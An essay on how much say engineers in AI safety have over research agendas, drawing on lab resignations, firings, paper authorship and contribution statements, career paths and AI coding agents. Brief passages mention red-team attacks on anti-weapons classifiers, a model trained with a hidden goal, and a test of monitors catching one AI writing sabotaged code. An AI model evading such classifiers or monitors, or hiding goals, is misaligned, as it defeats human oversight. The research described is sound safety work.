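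On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. The posts drew 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation, according to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

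Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". According to paddo, Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

This supports half of the commenter's case. People at every level of Anthropic do seem to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, although the company has described itself as safety-first and may have attracted such people rather than persuaded them. But the belief didn't stop the company from building AI. Coxon gave Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a likely reason: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." A company that expects its rivals to continue can fully agree with a warning and still think that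 stopping alone would achieve nothing.

Coxon was a researcher, so his case also bears on the promise of equal input. He received a sympathetic reply from the chief executive, but Anthropic did not change course. An engineer with as much input as Coxon could likewise get a sympathetic reply without changing the company's direction.

Coxon's resignation had more effect outside the company. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and grew further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Pressure from staff may work better through public attention, because a government, unlike an engineer, can slow down all the companies at once. It is hard to say how much of the response Coxon caused, since the chief executives had their own reasons.

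### Letters, resignations and their price

Resigning in public wasn't new. Fortune reported that at least eight more researchers had followed Leike out of OpenAI by August 2024, including John Schulman, another cofounder. In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described safety researchers leaving both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week. A resignation gets attention because the person knows the company from inside and is giving something up. But each person can resign only once, and the company loses the people who, on the commenter's theory, were keeping its beliefs in check.

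Leaving can also free people to speak. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, said the company had increasingly limited what he could say in published research, according to Fortune. He also thought people often dismissed warnings about AI as hype when they came from the industry. If he was right, staff who stay lose some of their credibility while adding to the company's.

When Leike resigned from OpenAI, departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and it could take back shares they had already earned if they did. After the news site Vox reported the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed, that OpenAI had never enforced the clause, and that it was changing the paperwork. OpenAI probably responded to the publicity so quickly because it gave up little by changing the terms and keeping them was embarrassing. In June 2024, current and former employees asked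 for more transparency and whistleblower protection in an open letter, which the OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024) summarises. Two years later, Coxon still gave up shares to leave Anthropic, as Mills reported.

The risk for people who stay became clearer in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a published letter to the company's safety oversight groups, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors and to preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models. They feared that the dismissals had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI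 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI gave no further explanation, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if the company's account is accurate, colleagues who work with outside evaluators now have a reason to be more careful about what they share, and some will be careful about things METR ought to know.

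The most successful staff revolt at any of these companies brought Altman back in November 2023. Employees with no formal authority over the board helped reverse its most important decision within days, because so many of them acted together and the company couldn't function without them. So the objection that junior staff can't change anything is too strong. But the employees used their power against a board that included the co-leader of Superalignment, and his team had more trouble getting chips afterwards.

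## What authorship and contribution records show

Most disagreements about research never lead to a resignation or an open letter. A lead accepts or rejects a proposed project, and outsiders see only the paper published months later. The names on the paper are often the best public evidence of who did what, so Anthropic's claim that all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author, is worth examining.

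### What the order of names means

In machine learning, the first author is usually the person who did the largest share of the work, and the last is usually the most senior, often the head of the group. Readers can infer much less from the order of the names in between. These are informal conventions, and other fields have different ones. Particle physicists, for example, often list authors alphabetically, so the first author may not have contributed more than the others.

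Work on large AI models has come to resemble particle physics in this respect. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records one participant making the comparison. Training such a model takes separate teams to run experiments, maintain the computing infrastructure, develop algorithms and look for problems such as bias or misuse, so a single list of names is a poor record of who did what.

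Author order matters a lot to some co-authors. According to *Hidden in the Middle*, an account of the culture of bioinformatics, most academic careers depend on authorship, especially first authorship and, in the life sciences, last authorship. Researchers use their papers to win funding and jobs. Co-authors therefore have a reason to bargain over the order, and a student who needs a first-author paper may be listed first, ahead of an engineer who doesn't need one.

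Some papers include a contribution statement, which lists what each author did. Several leading scientific journals require one, and many use a standard list of 14 roles called CRediT. One role, "conceptualization", includes forming a project's overarching goals, which is almost exactly the influence that Todd said engineers have less of. AI companies usually write their statements in their own words, so they can leave out conceptualization.

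Even a detailed contribution statement is written by the team it describes, and the senior author often decides the final wording. Anyone who feels left out has to raise it with their boss. The statements also cover only projects that went ahead and led to a paper.

### Twenty-nine authors and one safeguard

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that stop people from tricking Claude into helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic. According to a footnote, the first two contributed equally, and the eight people in the first and last groups of names were the core contributors. The other 21 are listed alphabetically, so Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and Jan Leike, who had moved there from OpenAI, come between Yijin Hua, who worked on infrastructure, and Mu Lin, who helped with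 management.

The contribution statement is more useful than the order:

| Part of the work | People credited |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Nobody |
| Guidance and supervision | Kaplan and Leike (high-level guidance); Mrinank Sharma, Ethan Perez and Jerry Wei (supervision) |
| Infrastructure | Andrew Persic, who led it for one part of the project, and 13 others |
| Methods and experiments | Hoagy Cunningham (probes, which read the model's internal activations); Wei, with Zihan Wang and Alwin Peng (the other classifiers); Logan Howard and Giulio Zhou (attacks on the classifiers) |
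| Writing | Sharma, who wrote most of it |

Almost half the authors worked on infrastructure, and two of them, Persic and Jordan Abderrachid, were core contributors. The paper therefore gives engineering work plenty of credit, but it doesn't list job titles, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic had hired any particular author as an engineer. Abderrachid, for example, made significant contributions to both the methods and the infrastructure of the probes, which could be the work of a researcher or an engineer.

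The table doesn't show who chose the research question, but the paper's introduction gives some clues. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had increased computation by about 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made them awkward to use in a product. Further testing had also found new ways around them. A version that needed less computation and was harder to get around was an obvious next project, and nobody may have had to argue for it. Sharma, the last author, was also the first author of the paper on the earlier classifiers, so he probably had a large influence on the choice.

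"High-level guidance" is harder to interpret. Kaplan and Leike may have decided that the company should keep working on classifiers, or they may have commented on the plan once or twice.

### Who counts as an author

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses Anthropic's tracing tools to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku works, including how it plans a rhyme before writing the line. The paper has 27 authors. Jack Lindsey was the lead contributor, and seven others were core contributors.

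The team sorted its contributions under seven headings: infrastructure and tooling, the interactive interface researchers use to explore the results, methodology, writing and review, "Support and Leadership", and two for case studies. As in the classifier paper, the contribution record has a clear place for engineering but not for choosing the research question.

Cunningham and Persic were core contributors to the classifier paper but not to this one. So neither paper reliably shows how senior they are at Anthropic or how much they usually decide.

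The acknowledgements show that a paper can have engineers as authors and still leave unnamed many of the other engineers it depended on. The paper thanks Sam Marks and Johannes Treutlein, whose earlier work was the basis for the model with a hidden goal used in one case study, but does not list them as authors. It thanks the people who trained Claude 3.5 Haiku and ran the computing cluster only as whole teams. The only person it names from any of the teams it thanks is Stuart Ritchie, who worked in communications.

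The Claude 3 Sonnet paper credits Conerly with arguing for his baseline, a rare record of an engineer's initiative. Gemma Scope 2 had a leader who was also one of its programmers. These four safety papers show that several arrangements exist, but they can't show how common any of them is, because three of the papers come from one company and all four reached publication.

### GPT-3 and its first two authors

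The best-known paper with engineers listed first is the GPT-3 paper. Andy Jones cited it in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* as evidence that the boundary between research and engineering was dissolving. The paper was about making language models more capable, not about safety, but several people who worked on it, including both engineers, later founded Anthropic.

The contribution statement in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, shows why Tom Brown and Ben Mann are listed first. Both helped build the large models, the training infrastructure and the methods for splitting a model across many chips. They also ran pre-training experiments and worked on the tasks used to test the finished model and the software for those tasks. Mann also helped collect and clean the training data, and checked how much it overlapped with the tests.

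The ideas that led to the project came largely from other people. The team credited Alec Radford with first showing that language models could do few-shot learning, which means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. It described Ilya Sutskever as an early advocate of making such models larger. Prafulla Dhariwal had written an early version of the code. The team also credited Dario Amodei, the last author, with designing and leading the research.

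Engineers therefore had the most prominent place on one of the most influential papers in AI, while Amodei was formally in charge of its direction. He also helped write the training infrastructure and run the experiments, so he did more than give programmers instructions. He and the two engineers presumably made many decisions together. Still, Jones's anecdote is much better evidence that OpenAI credited engineers than that engineers chose what to build.

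### How much Anthropic's claim proves

The claim that every Anthropic paper has an engineer among its authors is easy to satisfy when the author list is long. Suppose that a fraction *q* of potential authors are engineers and that a paper's *n* authors are a random draw from them. The chance that at least one is an engineer is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If only one person in ten were an engineer, a paper with 29 authors would still include at least one engineer 95% of the time, compared with 27% for a paper with three authors. Teams don't form at random, but short papers are clearly the harder test. Anthropic doesn't publish a list that would let anyone run that test.

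"Often as first author" is a stronger claim, but it is vague. If engineers made up half the staff and were first author on a third of the papers, Anthropic could fairly say "often", even though researchers would be first author twice as often. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know each first author's job at the time of the project, which is hard to find out when researchers and engineers share job titles.

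This claim is also in some tension with another on the same page, that engineers at Anthropic do lots of research and researchers do lots of engineering. The more the two roles overlap, the less it means for a first author to be an engineer. If "engineer" refers to someone's background, the claim shows that people without research careers behind them can get credit for research, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to apply. If it refers to someone who mainly carries out other people's projects, the claim would bear more directly on Todd's claim, but Anthropic would have to say which of its authors fit that description.

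None of this makes the claim doubtful. Given how much software these papers need, it would be surprising if engineers were missing from them.

### Leading and supporting in other sciences

Other sciences have far more contribution statements to study. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) collected 89,575 of them from *PNAS*, *Nature*, *Science* and *PLOS ONE*, with about two thirds coming from *PLOS ONE*. It examined which of the 25 most common activities the same people tended to do.

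The activities fell into three groups. Leadership consisted of conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting and writing. Direct support included collecting data, developing materials, performing experiments and analysing results. Indirect support included commenting, discussing, editing and providing something the project needed.

They then measured how widely each team shared leadership:

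*L* = authors with a leading role / all authors

In a team of ten, *L* is 0.1 if one person leads and 1 if everyone does. The average was about 0.4. The three researchers all designed the study and helped write it, so their team scored 1 on their own measure.

Most papers have no contribution statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to guess who had led each paper from information such as each author's career age, earlier papers and citations. It found about 79% of the leaders, and about 79% of the people it labelled as leaders were correctly labelled. They used it to estimate *L* for 16.4 million journal articles from 1950 to 2015. On papers where they could check, the estimated and actual values had a correlation of 0.66, so the estimates are useful across millions of papers but not very accurate for any single paper.

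Flatter teams were more likely to produce novel papers, which combined topics rarely found together, while more hierarchical teams more often developed existing ideas. Papers from hierarchical teams drew more citations in the first ten years, but papers from flat teams had more influence after twenty. Leaders were more productive on hierarchical teams, and the people supporting them were less productive. The pattern held when the researchers compared the same person on different teams and controlled for team size, field and funding, but they described the causes as unclear. For example, a lead who already has an unusual idea might choose to work with equals.

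They also found that hierarchy had become more common. The share of teams with *L* below 0.5 rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015.

Xu and colleagues suggested that giving junior scientists leading roles could make a team more innovative without hiring or firing anyone. For AI safety teams, their work is at best a reason to try this. Their large dataset contains only journal articles, while machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences and AI companies often post papers on their own websites. Safety teams also don't always need novelty. A company with a long list of sensible experiments to run may do better with a team that develops existing ideas.

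Their categories also measure control poorly. A hand count of the classifier paper, treating supervision as leadership, gives five leaders among 29 authors, or an *L* of about 0.17, which is unsurprising because large teams generally score low. Persic counts as a leader because he led infrastructure development, while Kaplan and Leike count as indirect support because they "provided" guidance. The method would therefore rank a founder of the company below one of the people who built the system. That ranking may fairly describe who did the work, but it is unlikely to reflect who could have stopped it.

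### Technicians

Before contribution statements existed, people who ran experiments for others often got no public credit. In *The Invisible Technician*, Shapin (1989) studied the laboratory of Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century English chemist. Boyle's paid assistants worked his air pump, tended the other equipment and recorded what happened, but his readers rarely learned their names. Some of the experiments would have failed without the assistants' skill in getting results from an unreliable machine.

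Denis Papin was an exception. He carried out many of the experiments in one of Boyle's later books and wrote much of the text, and Boyle acknowledged this in the preface. Papin's contribution was large by any modern standard, but the book still appeared as Boyle's. Shapin attributes this to social standing. Boyle was a gentleman who could vouch for a result on his own authority, whereas a paid assistant was thought to supply labour under somebody else's direction.

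Stephen Barley and Beth Bechky studied laboratory technicians for *In the Backrooms of Science* (1994). They found that technicians worked at an "empirical interface" between the physical world and scientists' account of it. Technicians looked after cells and instruments, dealt with problems, and turned the results into numbers and images that scientists could use.

The technicians' work took some general knowledge, such as the principles of cell biology, and a lot of knowledge of particular materials and machines. A technician could see whether cells were "happy" or align a flow cytometer, which measures cells as they pass through a laser beam. Few of the scientists could do these things. Technicians made many decisions about how to get an experiment to work, but the research belonged to the scientists, who also got most of the recognition.

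An engineer who can tell whether a model's surprising score is a discovery or a bug has a similar kind of knowledge.

Technical staff sometimes get full credit. Brian Kobilka, who shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, had trouble growing receptor crystals large enough to study with X-rays. Staff at Argonne National Laboratory modified their equipment to produce very small beams that suited his delicate samples. Kobilka later said that his team couldn't have worked out the receptor's structure without them, and they were named as co-authors on the paper. They influenced the research by making his question answerable, but he had brought the question to them.

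Bioinformaticians are probably a closer match for engineers in AI safety than laboratory technicians are, since they too write software and analyse data for research. According to *Hidden in the Middle*, they have complained that colleagues see them as providing a service, and that people sometimes forget their part in the work as a result.

Engineers in AI safety differ from technicians in several ways. They are well paid, and many have the same title and entry requirements as the researchers they work with, so they can move into a leading role more easily. Their software can also be the main result of a project. The air pump was a means of learning about air, but Anthropic both studied its classifiers and wanted to use them, so the people who made the classifiers work were doing the research, whatever their job title.

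Papers are also less important at an AI company than at a university. An engineer who gets a safeguard into Gemini may do a great deal for safety without ever appearing on a paper, and an executive who cancels a project won't appear on one either. Boyle's assistants usually had neither public credit nor control over the programme. Engineers in AI safety now get credit, and their papers document it well. But they contain very little about who set the goals, so they neither confirm nor refute Todd's claim.

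## How engineers become research leads

Engineers' careers offer some indirect evidence about who sets the research goals. If engineers often go on to lead research, their limited say over the agenda is often temporary; otherwise, it is closer to a permanent part of the job. People become research leads in technical AI safety by doing a PhD, working up from a contributor's job, completing a fellowship or residency, working independently, or founding an organisation. Many combine several of these routes.

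### The PhD

80,000 Hours describes a PhD as practically the default for anyone who wants to lead. It takes four to six years, and its main benefit is probably practice in setting and carrying out a research agenda. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then at DeepMind, recommended a machine learning PhD because his team was most short of people with that training or equivalent experience. He added that an undergraduate degree selects for people who can quickly understand and remember what is already known, whereas researchers have to be comfortable with what nobody understands yet.

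According to *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a decent chance of getting into a top-20 PhD programme takes roughly one workshop paper as first author and one major conference paper as third author. Reference letters also matter a lot. Engineering jobs don't reliably lead to publications or reference letters, so an engineer who decides late to do a PhD may first need a year or two as a research assistant.

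Students admitted to a PhD can still get stuck. Their supervisor may have little time for them, which is hard to find out in advance, or they may be tied to a topic they no longer believe in. They also work alone for long periods with little feedback. Catherine Olsson left a PhD in computational neuroscience after three years, partly because she found it solitary and slow. In *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), she said she had arrived with topics that interested her but no specific goal. She compared a PhD to a hackerspace, a shared workshop full of tools, where people get a lot done if they come with a project but not if they just start plugging things together.

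The vast majority of research leads had PhDs when 80,000 Hours wrote its review. Rogers-Smith thought this was because PhDs teach research skills that are hard to learn elsewhere, but the pattern could arise even if PhDs taught very little. PhD programmes mostly admit people who have already published, so many graduates would probably have become good researchers anyway. DeepMind generally wanted PhDs for its scientist jobs, so most of its leads were bound to have one. Many people who skipped the PhD spent those years running other people's experiments, which gave them less practice at leading.

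In April 2022, when the field had only about 300 technical people, Rogers-Smith could name ten leads without PhDs who seemed clearly worth funding, so a PhD wasn't strictly necessary. He still thought several of the ten might do much better work in five years' time if they got one.

### Five years while AI advances

The argument over PhDs depends partly on how long human researchers will be needed. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* suggests that if AI with human-level abilities across the board is 5 years away, PhD students probably won't do any useful work before it arrives, but that the delay from doing a PhD matters much less if it is 15 years away.

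80,000 Hours argued that the choice of whether to do a PhD shouldn't depend much on forecasts of when AI will arrive, because the forecasts are very uncertain and how well a path suits someone probably matters more. Students can also do useful research during a PhD, and they can leave if AI turns out to be close. People in any new job spend the first couple of years learning too.

A simple calculation shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose that someone who takes a job now does one unit of useful work a year until AI takes over the research in *T* years. With a five-year PhD, they do *u* units a year as a student and *r* units a year afterwards. The PhD is the better choice if:

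5*u* + (*T* − 5)*r* > *T*

The table gives the value that *r* has to exceed.

| Years until AI takes over (*T*) | Student's work worth half as much (*u* = 0.5) | Student's work worth 80% as much (*u* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 5 | No value is enough | No value is enough |

To be worthwhile for someone with 15 years left, a PhD only has to make them slightly more productive. If they have 7, it has to make them about twice as productive, unless their research as a student is already good. This calculation ignores what people learn in a job, and including that would weaken the case for a PhD. But a PhD could easily make someone several times as valuable if it turns them into a good lead and they wouldn't have become one otherwise.

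80,000 Hours still had its advice online in August 2026, but it first published the review in 2023 and based the argument on a view that transformative AI was plausible by the end of the 2030s. By 2026 there was more reason to look at the lower rows. Leike, now at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude was writing almost all of the research code and that a human-level automated alignment researcher was in sight. The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. A student who started in autumn 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2032, so the market could change before they graduate.

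Those employers also expected research taste, which a good PhD is supposed to teach, to become more valuable. So the case for a PhD in 2026 is weaker than it was, but it hasn't disappeared. It is strongest for someone who has a good supervisor, can work on safety from the first year and is willing to leave early. Leaving isn't always easy, though. Olsson wanted to leave after two years, but her university was strict about leaves of absence, so she spent a third year trying to make the PhD work.

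### Rising from an engineering job

Engineers can also become leads by gradually doing more of the research, but Rogers-Smith warned that they get less time for research than PhD students. Daniel Ziegler's account of his job in *PhD or programming?* helps explain why. In 2018 he became the first research engineer on OpenAI's safety team. He estimated that perhaps 75% of a machine learning researcher's work, such as building models, running experiments and fixing bugs, was the same as an engineer's. Research scientists also kept up with the literature and thought of new research directions. Ziegler often decided which experiment to run next, but the larger ideas mostly came from the scientists.

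He also took over programming from Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, which gave them more time to think about how to design their alignment schemes. This was sensible, but it meant that the people who already chose the research direction got more practice at choosing it. An engineer who is very good at engineering may find it especially hard to move into leading research.

Ziegler thought that colleagues listened to his opinions about where the work should go, and that he could move into setting more of the direction if he wanted to. But he had been there for only about four months, and it is harder to get a project to lead than to have colleagues listen to your opinions.

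As a research software engineer at Google Brain, Olsson divided her time between colleagues' projects and one that was her own idea. Her manager helped with that project, and other people joined after the prototypes began to work. A small project like this lets an engineer practise making the main decisions without risking much if they turn out badly, but it requires a manager who will give the engineer time for it.

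### Three careers

Ziegler had studied computer science at MIT, where he helped prove that a file system would never lose data. Stanford accepted him for a machine learning PhD even though he had hardly any experience in the field. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do and no safety research idea of his own that he thought would matter. He had also received a worrying genetic test result, which turned out to be a false alarm.

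After a couple of months off, Ziegler spent about six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview. He and a housemate worked through a list of about 50 papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They read one or two a day and rebuilt a handful of the systems. Ziegler sometimes programmed for 12 hours a day. He got the job, along with an offer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit.

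Wiblin and Harris contrasted these six weeks with the six years a PhD might have taken. The comparison makes the shortcut look better than it was, because the six weeks got Ziegler a job carrying out other people's ideas, while a PhD would have trained him to develop his own. He had also done strong research as an undergraduate. In the interview, he said he wanted to move towards having his own agenda, partly because a clearer view of the goal would help him make better engineering decisions.

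According to METR's page on him, Daniel Ziegler spent three years at OpenAI, working on GPT-3 and on training models with human feedback, then two years at Redwood Research before leading METR's research on AI agents. The METR job is the first that clearly put him in charge of a line of research, about five years after he joined OpenAI. He may have chosen some projects earlier, such as a 2019 paper on training language models with human preferences, of which he was first author, although the safety team already had that direction when he described it in 2018. He has since left METR. His dblp bibliography page lists a 2025 paper he co-wrote with a large group that included Leike and Chris Olah, both at Anthropic.

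Olsson's route was less direct. In spring 2016, while thinking about leaving her PhD, she contacted Greg Brockman, whom she knew slightly from MIT. OpenAI gave her a trial programming task for her spare time, then hired her as a software engineer. There she worked on a way to measure the progress of a system that played the computer game Dota 2, by having it play against its past and future versions. In 2018, after moving to Google Brain, she said she couldn't yet choose and lead a research direction on her own, but was working towards that.

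By July 2020, Catherine Olsson was a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, where she funded technical research (Collins, *Catherine Olsson ’08*, 2020). She was therefore helping to decide what other people studied before she had clearly led a research programme of her own. By August 2022, she was a member of technical staff at Anthropic and worked on interpretability (The Gradient Podcast, *Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage*, 2022).

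At Anthropic, Olsson did most of the research on induction heads, with Olah as her mentor. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next again. Olah had found the first clue, a sudden change during the training of a small model, and had the idea of looking at which predictions changed most. Olsson led the data collection and analysis. She had begun to choose research questions by 2018, on a small scale and with help, but the starting question in her best-known research was largely Olah's.

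Olah writes on his website that he worked at Google Brain, co-founded the journal *Distill*, led interpretability research at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. In 2018, just after he announced his move to OpenAI, Olsson praised his interpretability work at Google. He was probably choosing his own questions by then, before he led the research at OpenAI. Rogers-Smith later named him and Christiano as examples of leads who had set good new agendas.

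Olah's career is weak evidence about promotion from engineering, since he doesn't seem to have spent long building other people's experiments. It is better evidence of how having a research agenda can help someone's career. He pursued the same line of research at three employers and ended up with a founder's control over it, while Ziegler and Olsson changed subjects when they changed jobs.

All three careers are easy to find because they went well. The podcast presented Olsson and Ziegler's path as one that others could copy, and both of them agreed. Podcasts rarely interview someone who studied for six weeks and failed the interview, or an engineer who spent five years asking to lead a project and never got one. Engineers can't estimate their odds from the people who succeeded without knowing how many tried.

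### Too few people to supervise

Olsson's manager helped with her first project, and Olah later mentored her. Many engineers can't get that kind of help. The people MATS interviewed said organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise others, even when they had the money to hire. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls, so organisations look for people who need little supervision and can contribute immediately. Some larger employers had enough supervisors but were held back by internal limits on staff numbers.

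BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, reached a similar conclusion in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, after speaking to hiring managers in research, policy and communications. The managers had most trouble finding people who could own and lead work independently and who cared deeply about the risks. Because few people have five years of experience in AI safety, they would accept a strong record on similar projects elsewhere, or even a few impressive projects.

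BlueDot's sketches of ideal candidates show why it is hard for engineers to become research leads. The ideal engineer can turn vague requirements into a working system, and the ideal engineering lead has also built and led teams of engineers. The ideal research lead has publications, well-known expertise and a record of asking questions that open up new directions. Someone can excel in either engineering role without having any of the evidence that employers want from a research lead.

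These organisations had fewer than 50 staff, so a big company might be more willing to train people. BlueDot also used its findings to advertise a course, and both it and MATS benefit if people think the field is short of well-prepared candidates. But their main finding was that employers wanted people who could already work alone, which does little to promote short courses.

People learn to work independently by making research decisions while someone experienced corrects them, but employers that lack such supervisors prefer to hire people who can already do so. If these employers don't train juniors, they will have few new supervisors later.

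### Fellowships and their numbers

Some people get started through fellowships, in which a mentor takes on a newcomer for a few months and employers can see the person's work before deciding whether to hire them. Residencies at AI companies are similar and sometimes longer. OpenAI's lasted six months, and several others, including Google's, lasted a year. Participants learn to take a project from a question to a written result, usually on a subject the mentor knows well.

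*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships that year. That is about seven or eight times the number of people 80,000 Hours estimated were doing technical work on the gravest risks in 2022. The review doesn't show how the total was calculated, and some of its sources may include policy research. Some people do more than one fellowship, so the total may count them twice.

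Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to the same review, which drew this figure from its author's unpublished research. Many people apply to several programmes, so the share who get into at least one can be higher. Someone who applied to five, with an independent 3% chance at each, would have about a 14% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.97⁵). The decisions aren't fully independent, though, because the same strengths and weaknesses count everywhere.

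Luck probably matters too. Even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well, and programmes with thousands of applicants can't spend long on each. Many programmes leave places unfilled because they judge the remaining applicants not good enough. They may be right, but with selection this uncertain, some of those applicants would probably have done well. The review suggests that programmes refer promising candidates they had to reject to other programmes, perhaps straight to the interview stage.

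The best-known figures on what fellows do next come from MATS, which reports that 80% of alumni who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and 10% founded AI safety organisations. These figures are weak evidence of how many became research leads, because the 80% includes contributors, and founders don't always direct research. MATS is also unusually prestigious and selective, so many of its fellows might have found jobs without it. An analysis of several programmes, including some in governance, also suggested around 80%, but its author warned that the number might be unreliable. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that the true share across all late-stage fellowships, which come late in a person's preparation for the field, is unlikely to be much above 80% and could well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

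Even if a somewhat lower share stayed in the field, say 80% of 2,000 fellows, 1,600 people would need places. At yams's estimate of five to ten Iterators for each extra manager, the field would need 160 to 320 more managers for one year's fellows. The real number is smaller because some fellows already have jobs or go to universities, but fellowships are clearly producing juniors much faster than the field is producing supervisors.

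### What three months can show

Employers often can't tell from a three-month project whether a fellow can work independently, partly because the fellow may make only one or two important choices of direction in that time. The mentor may also have proposed the project, and can use regular meetings to correct a bad plan before it does much damage. A successful project therefore looks much the same whether the fellow had good judgement or followed good advice.

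An example with invented numbers shows how little an employer learns from one successful project. Suppose the employer starts out thinking a fellow is equally likely to be independent or to need close guidance. Suppose also that projects fellows choose and run alone succeed 60% of the time for the independent ones and 40% of the time for the others. One success raises the employer's confidence that the fellow is independent from 50% to 60%. The employer would have to see six more successes than failures to be more than 90% confident.

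If a good mentor raises the success rates to 80% and 75%, one success raises the employer's confidence only to about 52%. So the supervision that helps a fellow produce a good paper also makes the paper weaker evidence. This helps explain why employers prefer a recommendation from a trusted colleague, who may have seen how the fellow reacted when the first plan failed.

MATS's interviewees wanted ways to watch candidates for longer. They also suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of independence, research taste, speed and communication, because ordinary academic references praise nearly everyone. Some suggested four-week work trials instead. An employer could then see four or five times as many people and learn who works well in that organisation, but would learn even less about whether someone can choose a good research project.

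### Working alone and starting something new

Independent research lets people choose their own questions from the first day. Neel Nanda did several research internships after graduating from Cambridge, then worked under Olah at Anthropic. By his 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he was working independently and producing material to help others enter interpretability. By the following year he was leading a team. Working with experienced mentors first probably made it much easier for him to pick good problems on his own.

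80,000 Hours warns that many people struggle to learn independently because they have so little structure and mentorship. They may also spend a year on a bad idea because nobody tells them to stop. As a short test for people considering theoretical work, Rogers-Smith suggests spending about 50 hours reading about one topic and another 50 trying to say something new about it. A finished project can also help with employers, since few other kinds of evidence show what someone chose to do without a supervisor.

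Founding an organisation is the quickest way to get formal authority over an agenda, and it requires no particular training. But it doesn't teach anyone to develop a good agenda, and founders have to raise money, hire people and manage them, which takes time away from research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only anecdotal evidence on how scarce good founders are. The 10% of MATS alumni who founded organisations show that newcomers can do it, but the figure doesn't show how many of those organisations lasted or produced useful research.

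### Going back, and staying an engineer

People also move towards engineering. Ziegler gave up a PhD, the usual training for a lead, to become an engineer. Olsson went from funding other people's research to running experiments on a question that Olah had begun to study. Since most experimental leads also program, people who make this move can still use what they have learned, and a former grantmaker may judge better than most people which experiments matter.

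There are good reasons to remain an engineer. Olsson preferred working in a team and getting quick results. Engineers can also earn far more than PhD students. They can be hard to replace, and a team that turns its best engineer into a mediocre lead may lose more than it gains. Ziegler thought that if OpenAI hadn't hired him, the safety team would have had one fewer engineer for at least six months, although he thought people with their own research agendas were probably even harder to replace.

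Engineers who don't want to invent an agenda can still choose among existing ones. Before joining OpenAI, Ziegler compared what different safety groups were doing and picked the approach he found most promising. He said this let him build on other people's thinking while making the decision himself. An engineer with several offers can do the same, and a research lead whose agenda doesn't persuade good engineers will have trouble carrying it out.

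## What AI agents change in the division of work

A research lead who can't persuade engineers to join a project can now hand much of it to AI agents. These are systems built on language models that write code, run it and fix their own errors over hours or days. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the vast majority of people he met at the leading AI companies now programmed entirely through AI, and that they increasingly used it to write tests and check the code too.

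The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. On that view, agents would replace research contributors but not research leads. However, an engineer's work includes many decisions that still have to be made when an agent writes the code.

### The decisions that remain

In the earlier example of testing whether one AI model can catch another writing sabotaged code, an engineer might once have spent weeks building the test. With agents, the engineer instead writes instructions that define sabotage, name the models to compare and limit the spending. The engineer might start one agent on the coding tasks and another on the monitor, make sure the two parts work together, and read enough of the results to tell a discovery from a bug. Leads do much the same for junior staff when they scope a project and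 review its design.

Even with agents, the engineer doesn't choose sabotage as the topic, find the computing power or persuade a company to use the monitor. Engineers already made most of the design decisions before agents arrived, but they made them while writing the code. An engineer who delegates the code has to make them in advance. If the instructions don't define sabotage, the agent will pick a definition, and the engineer may never look at it. Engineers who delegate carelessly can therefore lose some of their influence over the design of experiments, which is where they have had the most.

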